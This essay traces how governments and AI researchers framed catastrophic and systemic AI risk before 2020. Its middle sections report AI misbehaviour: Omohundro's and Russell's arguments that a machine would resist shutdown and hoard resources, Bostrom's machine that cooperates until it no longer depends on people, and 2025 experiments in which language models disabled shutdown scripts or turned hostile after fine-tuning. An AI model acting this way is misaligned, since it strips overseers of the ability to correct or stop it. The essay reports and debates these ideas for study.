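# How governments and AI researchers described catastrophic and systemic AI risk before 2020

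## The debate before 2020: people, documents and terms

Catastrophic and systemic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence does harm on the scale of a whole society, the world economy or the human species. Writers had speculated about it since the nineteenth century, and between about 2009 and 2019 professional AI researchers and governments took up the subject. They disagreed about what kind of danger AI posed, often when discussing the same machines. Some feared that people would lose control of machines far cleverer than themselves. Others expected engineering accidents like those in aircraft and power plants. Some compared AI with a pandemic, some treated it as a matter for armies and police, and some worried about damage spreading through markets and jobs.

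### Terms

Officials of the period usually began by distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or labelling images. General AI, or AGI, would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, defines both terms and describes "a broad chasm" between the two. The distinction has since become less clear. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden et al. (2023) described language models as the first systems to come near general purpose, since one network trained to predict the next word of a text could also add numbers, summarise and hold a conversation.

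Superintelligence is a more distant prospect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and deliberately left open how it would be built. Much of the fear about it concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions have major consequences. The remedy many researchers worked on was value alignment, which means making a system pursue what its users or humanity want.

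Two terms describe the size of a harm. A global catastrophic risk threatens serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk threatens extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered. A third term, systemic risk, describes how harm spreads. A failure passes through connected parts and damages a whole system, as losses on American mortgages spread through the world's banks in 2008.

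Other terms classify risks by cause. Accident risk is unintended harm from faulty design, training or use of an AI system. Misuse risk comes from people who deliberately use AI to attack or deceive. Structural risk arises when AI changes incentives and competition, without a single accident or attacker as the cause. For example, if two countries each cut their safety tests short because they fear the other will deploy first, they create a structural risk even if every engineer does good work.

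Sociologists call the schemas people use to interpret an issue "frames". Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* how professionals, users and journalists compete to establish their favoured frames when a technology is new. Framing a risk means choosing what kind of problem it is, which suggests who should deal with it and how.

Suppose a bank's trading program, which buys and sells shares without human approval, sells far more than it should one afternoon, and prices drop. An engineer may call this a bug, caused by testing the software only on calm days, and recommend better testing and an off switch. A security official may ask whether somebody used the program as a weapon by feeding it false news to make it sell. If so, the remedy is to find the attacker and secure the system. A central banker may be more concerned with how other firms' programs respond.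 If dozens of firms run similar programs that sell because prices are falling, one bank's modest error can threaten the financial system, and the remedy is a rule that halts trading. All three could be right, but the engineer's repair would leave the market exposed to the next shock, and halting trading would not catch the attacker.

According to Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of US equity trading.

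### Deep learning and AlphaGo

In machine learning, a computer derives rules from examples, whereas older "expert systems" relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. A practitioner chooses a mathematical model with adjustable parameters, often many millions, and defines a score that measures how well the model fits the examples. Training means adjusting the parameters to raise the score. The practitioner then tests the model on examples not used in training. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, in which many simple units each combine several inputs and pass the result on.

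The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had moved away from them. According to the Cornell computer scientist Selman, in an undated set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, the neural networks had lacked computing power and data by several orders of magnitude. From 2012 the hardware was good enough. On a popular image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people.

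Selman thought the most important change was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for planning and reasoning, assuming that machines would somehow get information about their surroundings. Once perception worked, researchers could use those methods in the real world. He reported that within about five years of 2009, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had gone from seeing no great urgency to seeing dramatic acceleration. This is one well-placed insider's impression, and he added that his colleagues had no consensus on what to do.

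The National Science and Technology Council warned that even the best trained models could fail unpredictably. For example, researchers could make images that looked like random noise to a person but that a model confidently labelled as a particular object. Engineers also usually could not extract a simple explanation of why a model worked.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that specialists had long regarded as a grand challenge for AI. Most officials did not follow image-recognition scores, but two days after this match South Korea's government announced an investment of one trillion won ($863 million), according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Park Geun-hye said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught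 the country the importance of AI "before it is too late".

China's State Council issued its own national AI plan on 20 July 2017, with targets through 2030 (DigiChina, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, 2017). In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee noted that this was less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese player Ke Jie. The match may have influenced the plan, though a plan of that size probably took longer than two months to prepare.

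The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol a "watershed moment" in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee had opened its inquiry a week after the match ended, but the reason it gave was that the government had failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. DeepMind told the committee that AlphaGo could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go".

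### The people and institutions

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a learned society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. One group examined popular fears about loss of control, another examined shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal use, and a third examined ethics and law. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism of the location but did not want anyone to take the comparison too far. The biologists had suddenly gained a new power to alter genes, and had met during a moratorium on the research. By contrast, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote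 in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI scientists were open about finding their own field's pace somewhat disappointing. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new programme of periodic studies at Stanford University back to the panel.

Company laboratories built the most advanced AI systems. Prominent ones included DeepMind, Microsoft's research arm and, from the end of 2015, OpenAI. Their researchers also advised governments on the risks.

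Several small institutes worked on existential risk. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He first meant it to build a safe advanced AI, and it later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, which started in the United States in 2014, organised open letters and gave out research grants with $10 million from the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

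The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president and manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In May 2016 the NSTC set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Treasury, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, monitored risks to the financial system. In Britain, Parliament took the lead. The Commons committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind.

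These circles overlapped. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a hearing on 24 May 2016, lists written evidence from AAAI alongside a joint submission from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the Future of Life Institute. Going by Conn's *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (2016), at least four of the 25 members of the 2009 panel (Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Horvitz and Milind Tambe) spoke seven years later at the first two White House workshops on AI.

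### Chronology, 2009 to 2019

- August 2009: Horvitz and Selman released the interim report of the AAAI panel.
- November 2012: the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- July 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute released an open letter on robust and beneficial AI.
- July 2015: the same institute released an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons.
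- June 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- September 2016: Peter Stone and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the Stanford study.
- 12 October 2016: the NSTC published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 12 October 2016: the Commons committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*.
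- 16 January 2017: the British government's reply appeared, a date that comes from the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*.
- May 2017: Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe and colleagues posted *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of researchers.
- 20 July 2017: China's State Council issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*.
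- November 2017: the Financial Stability Board published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services*.
- February 2018: Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.
- March 2018: the Future of Humanity Institute published Ding's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (2018).
- April 2018: a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*
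- February 2019: Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*.
- May 2019: the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*.
- November 2019: the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent Congress its *Interim Report*.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Specialists wrote nearly all of these documents. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines what a wider public read about AI. Fast and Horvitz collected every article the *New York Times* had published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read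 each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it contained. One of the concerns was that humans lose control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet, the hostile network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds became more numerous after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, so these articles increased faster than AI coverage as a whole.

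That figure is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz found across thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Because mentions were so rare, they counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers had marked it. They had checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and about 80% of the paragraphs with at least one vote did express that concern. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the same holds for loss of control, perhaps a fifth of the 231 mentions are mistakes. If the error rate was steady over time, it would make a trend harder to see but would not create one.

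As a further check, the researchers trained a classifier on the newspaper labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The rise appeared there too, and the classifier was right about 80% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. Reddit's users are not a random sample of the public, but the editors of the *New York Times* don't choose what they post.

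One of the study's examples is a 2009 article about Horvitz's own Asilomar panel, a group of computer scientists who debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Most of them doubted that any large-scale loss of control was coming, and the group that examined the question wanted to tell the public so. The article still counted towards the rise in fear, because the workers marked what a paragraph mentioned, even if nobody in it believed the danger was real.

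## The fear of losing control of superintelligent machines

Horvitz's panel was debating an old idea. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Turing thought people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments, but the prospect still worried him. Over the next sixty years, a few writers, including Russell, developed this worry into an argument with separate premises.

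People who feared losing control of superintelligent machines argued that machines can become more intelligent than people and, once they are good at designing machines, may improve themselves quickly. They also argued that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, good or bad, and that a capable machine would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, whatever its goal. Nobody, they added, knew how to write down a goal that would be safe to pursue with that much power. If all this is true, people could lose control of the first superintelligence they build even if everyone involved meant well. Before 2020 nearly every step of the argument was theoretical, because no machine was capable enough to test it on.

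### Machines more intelligent than people

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor, much as a child is taught. This resembles how engineers train AI today.

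Half a century later, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a prominent report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Its seventeen authors, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intent of its own, or was likely to do so soon. They said a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". As evidence, they pointed out that every existing system did one kind of task and had taken years of specialised work.

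Russell replied in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that it was as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they had always known there would never be a cure. He could not imagine what evidence would show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He had also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

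Russell was right that the panel gave no reasons for the word "possible". But he took the sentence to mean that human-level AI is impossible, whereas the panel was writing about film-style robots, in a report on life in a typical North American city up to 2030. The panel's evidence about specialised systems was accurate in 2016, but general-purpose language models soon made it out of date. The Stanford report is also weaker as a second opinion than it looks, because five of its seventeen authors, including Stone, had sat on the 2009 panel, according to AAAI's published list of participants.

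Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected to the idea of a machine "smarter than humans", arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and nobody can rank minds on a single scale. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

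### Self-improvement

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would, he argued, be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers on AI risk spent much of their effort on that condition.

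Good supported building the machine, and the first sentence of his paper states that human survival depends on building it early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, and thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. He also expected little delay between human-level machines and far better ones. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

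*Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, describes his argument that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every rival and shape the whole future. This argument depends on fast progress, because with slow progress several machines of similar ability would probably exist at once, and people would have time to react.

The 2009 panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and was sceptical overall. Horvitz and Selman reported this scepticism without giving the panel's reasons. Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as "too alarmist". Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out which kinds of acceleration were likely. The panel also favoured research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimise surprises.

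A more specific reason for doubt is that a machine is also limited by the data it learns from and the chips it runs on, and rewriting its code gives it no more of either. Good's argument also leaves open how much each round of redesign would add. If the first round adds 10% to a machine's original ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20%. If each round adds at least as much as the last, growth has no such limit. Good gave no evidence about which would happen.

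In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which the company's Gemini models propose and test improvements to computer programs. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%. So a model can help to improve its successors, as Good expected, though people still chose the problem and ran the training. One gain is not enough to tell whether later gains would grow or shrink.

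### High intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that people should not count on a very intelligent machine being wise and kind. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Since a search for the best plan can serve any end, he treated intelligence and final goals as independent. His orthogonality thesis states that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

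Bostrom allowed some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also tried to keep the thesis independent of disputes in moral philosophy. There may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about pain in the normal way except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still plan as well as anyone.

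Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-wrote the Stanford report, objected that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell agreed that it might well understand, but denied that understanding would make it stop. Making a self-driving car a better driver, he wrote, does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

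This answers Brooks if he meant that such a program is impossible. If he meant that it is unlikely, he may have had a point, because engineers who can build a machine that understands people so well may also be able to use that understanding to tell it what they want. The orthogonality thesis does not settle how likely such a program is, since Bostrom limited the thesis to what is logically possible.

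In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested something close to Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. This fits Bostrom's thesis, since a little training left a capable model with very different apparent aims. But nobody had trained the model to be hostile, so even if intelligence and goals are logically independent, engineers cannot simply set a real model's goals to whatever they choose.

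### Resources and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He argued that any sufficiently advanced system would have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless its designers counteracted them. He used the example of a chess-playing robot in a talk at Memphis in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

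Suppose a chess-playing robot measures the utility of an outcome by the number of games it wins. For each possible action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its estimated probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. The robot wins no more games if its owner unplugs it today, but may win thousands if it prevents this, so the calculation favours resisting the owner, although nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. The calculation also favours acquiring more energy and computing power, and protecting the robot's measure of utility from changes, because a robot reprogrammed to prefer draughts would win fewer games of chess. Omohundro doubted that designers could solve this by forbidding a system to modify itself, because a capable system would treat the ban as an obstacle and might build a second program to do the forbidden work.

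Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a general pattern he called instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he noted that most people fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

Bostrom was also more cautious than Omohundro, who expected a self-improving system to remove its own irrationalities so that nobody could exploit them. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste a fortune travelling in circles. Bostrom saw no general reason for an agent to remove every such inconsistency, since it loses little if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. He also did not expect every agent to hoard resources. An agent might find the effort not worthwhile if it lacked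 technology that made resources easy to acquire, or if it had equally powerful competitors. His reasoning therefore best fits a machine with no serious rivals, and the likelihood of such a machine again depends on the speed of self-improvement.

Some well-known scientists rejected the premise. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replied that no instinct is needed. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. He compared the idea of simply switching off a superintelligence to the idea of beating AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

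Burden et al. describe a result by Nate Soares and colleagues on why it is difficult to write an off switch into a machine's goal. If the machine's utility function gives shutdown too low a value, the machine will resist it. If the value is too high, the machine gains by behaving so badly that people have to shut it down. If the designers set the value so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, it has reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

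All this assumes a machine that consistently maximises expected utility. People are the most generally intelligent beings known, and as Burden et al. note, they do not obviously do this. Whether a superintelligence would have to is an open question.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether language models would resist being shut down. They gave models a series of simple tasks on a computer and warned them that the machine would shut down before the series was complete. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script to keep working, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, and one did so in 97% of trials in the most extreme condition. The rate varied widely with the wording of the instructions, which suggests that the behavior is less stable than a drive. The models may merely have learned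 in training to finish their tasks. Russell would still find this worrying, because the robot in his coffee example also resists shutdown in order to finish its task.

### Paperclips and other badly specified goals

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, expressed the problem of specifying goals mathematically. If a system can affect n features of the world but its objective includes only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining features to extreme values, because the objective gives it no reason to preserve them. For example, a program that controls a city's traffic lights might have the sole objective of making car journeys as short as possible. Every second of green for pedestrians delays some cars, and pedestrians' waiting time is not in the objective, so the best solution by that objective is one in which pedestrians hardly ever cross.

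In Bostrom's paperclip example, an extreme case, someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. There is always more metal to use, so it turns the Earth and everything on it, including people, into paperclips and factories. It also stops people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Its goal does not include human survival, so it kills people even though it does not hate them.

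Bostrom argued that asking for exactly one million paperclips would not solve the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Its sensors may be faulty or its memories false. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000 after the first count, and each further count cuts it tenfold. The second count raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the third raises it to 99.999%. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a machine with nothing else to do always has a reason to count again. It could end up using the whole planet to build better counting equipment. *Superintelligence 12* explains that Bostrom called this kind of failure infrastructure profusion.

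The reasoning depends on special conditions, as Bostrom noted in 2012 when he worked through a version with 32 paperclips. Extra checking must not sacrifice anything the machine values, and no other action may have a higher expected utility. A person with several aims stops counting because there are better things to do. A deadline also helps, because if the goal is to have made a million paperclips by midnight, counting after midnight cannot change the result. The example is therefore not a prediction about every machine with a modest goal, but it shows that an instruction to stop can fail for a reason its author never considered, even when the task is making paperclips, which is easier to describe than most tasks people care about.

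Of the premises behind this fear, the least speculative was that a system could score well without doing the job it was meant to do. Programmers already knew of such systems, and many more cases have appeared since. Before 2020, researchers could only theorize about whether the same fault in a far more capable system would be a catastrophe or an expensive nuisance.

### Bostrom's case and Russell's

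Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that human minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, and that a mind people design could lie almost anywhere in that space. He thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He also argued that good behaviour would prove little about a machine's aims, because a machine that values only digits of pi might cooperate with people while it depends on them, then turn on them once it expects to get more digits without them. His book states that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near.

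Russell blamed what he called the standard model of his own field, in which engineers write an objective and build a machine to optimise it. The better the machine becomes at optimising, the more damage a faulty objective can do. He thought this was already happening on social media, where programs set to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate users' preferences. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine, so a reader who doubts Good's premise can still accept most of it.

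He also proposed a fix based on three principles. The machine's only purpose is to satisfy human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices. The mathematical version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

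A robot that is unsure whether a plan would benefit its owner has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to its owner. Going ahead has an expected value of −5, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and leaves the switch working, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is the average of +10 and 0, or +5. The robot therefore does best by letting its owner decide. If it were certain that the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

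The result depends on an owner who knows which plans are good and presses the button only for bad ones. Russell claimed to have proved a benefit in only some cases, under assumptions he called reasonable "if not strictly true".

### Hawking and Musk

Most people first heard of these ideas in 2014. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists published an opinion piece in The Independent titled *Stephen Hawking*. It used the film *Transcendence* to introduce the subject. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

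In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that with it "we're summoning the demon". He also suggested regulatory oversight at the national and perhaps the international level, as the full quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* shows. The Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) reported this proposal, but quoted the demon remark in its headline and opened with "robot overlords".

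In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software he used to communicate, and he added that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened the scenario to the *Terminator* films.

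These short statements left out part of the argument. Hawking described a machine that would redesign itself at an increasing rate and people who evolve too slowly to compete. He combined Good's intelligence explosion with a contest between species, but did not discuss what the machine's goals would be or why they might be hard to specify. Musk's demon suggests malice, which neither Bostrom nor Russell assumed, but his man with the pentagram, who is sure he can control what he summons, is close to their worry about overconfident builders. Musk also suggested a role for regulators, which the theorists had said less about.

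The publicity brought money and attention, but it annoyed many people who built AI systems. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI expert's reply to Hawking, said that people would never be "silicon slaves". Russell himself thought the films' spontaneously evil machines were extremely unlikely.

### Too early, or bad for the field

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had also sat on the 2009 panel, compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start working on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, he argued, people would not wait forty-nine years before working on a way to stop it. He also objected to the comparison with Mars because companies were spending heavily on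 more capable AI, while no one was trying to send billions of people to Mars.

The computer scientist Michael Littman made a better version of Ng's objection in 2015, when he said that proposing specific safety mechanisms before anyone understood general AI was like designing airbags before the invention of the car. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected dozens of such objections, sorted them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", and replied to this one that safety researchers had published a great deal. The amount published does not show that the work would fit the machines when they arrived, though some of it did prove useful. The 2025 experiments on shutdown, for example, used a kind of system Omohundro had not foreseen to test a prediction he had made seventeen years earlier.

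Other critics thought the warnings did harm. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel feared that a society mainly suspicious of AI would slow its development or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe. Oren Etzioni, who belonged to both panels, compared the alarm to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and complained that predictions of doom ignored the medical errors and car accidents AI could prevent. Russell called this backwards, arguing that nuclear power lost much of its promise because of accidents such as Chernobyl. From 1991 to 2010, the world's net nuclear capacity grew each year by about a tenth as much as it had just before that disaster. His figures also partly support the Stanford panel, since they show how far public fear can hold back a technology after something has gone wrong.

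Some researchers who took the danger seriously still expected people to cope. In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that things would go well by default at 90%. He expected AI systems to have smaller failures before any that could cause extinction, and he expected researchers to learn from them, as they had begun to do with unfair algorithms. But the machine Bostrom described, which cooperates for as long as it depends on people, would give no such warning.

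## What surveys of AI researchers found

Shah, Ng and Russell each spoke for themselves, and outsiders could not tell how many of their colleagues agreed. From 2012 several teams surveyed AI researchers to find out, and the White House was among those that quoted the results. Readers often confused three questions: when AI would match human abilities, how good or bad the outcome would be, and whether safety research deserved more effort. An answer to one does not settle the others, since a researcher may expect human-level AI only in 2090 and still think it dangerous enough to want safety research now.

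### The samples

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and reported their views in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 549 people they questioned, 170 (31%) replied. The replies came from 72 of the 111 people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 43 of the 88 at a conference on the philosophy of AI that Müller organised, 26 of the roughly 250 members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

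Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know what more established researchers thought. In March 2016, AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to AI. Eighty (41%) replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of human-level AI.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of 1,634 authors, 352 (21%) replied. In early 2017, Walsh collected answers from 200 authors at general AI conferences and 101 robotics researchers for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which gives no response rate. For comparison, he also questioned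 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang's team again surveyed researchers from the two machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people, including those who had answered in 2016, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported the answers on policy and trust, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the forecasts.

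### When human-level AI would come

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided familiar terms such as AGI because they thought these would put some people off. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which the probability of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for 50% was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates raise an average a great deal.

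Walsh suspected that people who attend conferences on general AI expect it early, so he surveyed a broader sample using the same definition. His AI researchers gave even odds of it arriving by 2061, and his roboticists by 2065. Ordinary news readers said 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's experts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the general-AI group had answered 2040 but the 29 most-cited authors had answered 2050, so the choice of sample accounts for only about half of the gap between the two surveys' experts. Walsh also offered respondents a short list of dates, with none between 2050 and 2075, and estimated his medians by interpolation.

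Grace and colleagues used a much more demanding definition, in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their respondents gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The team took the similarity to Walsh's result as a sign that both were robust. But doing every task better and more cheaply than people is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, so it ought to come later. The agreement may mean that respondents had a rough idea of "human-level AI" in mind and paid little attention to the definition.

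In the same survey, the wording of a question changed the answer. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines could do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. A job is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, chooses a treatment, operates and checks on recovery. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could therefore do every job better and more cheaply too, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. But respondents put even odds on every task in 45 years and on every job in 122 years, which put the date for jobs at 2138, 77 years after the date for tasks.

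The team randomly assigned different questions to different people, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Perhaps people who picture a surgeon or a teacher think of obstacles that they would not consider when reading the phrase "every task". A journalist could have accurately quoted either 2061 or 2138 as the opinion of leading researchers.

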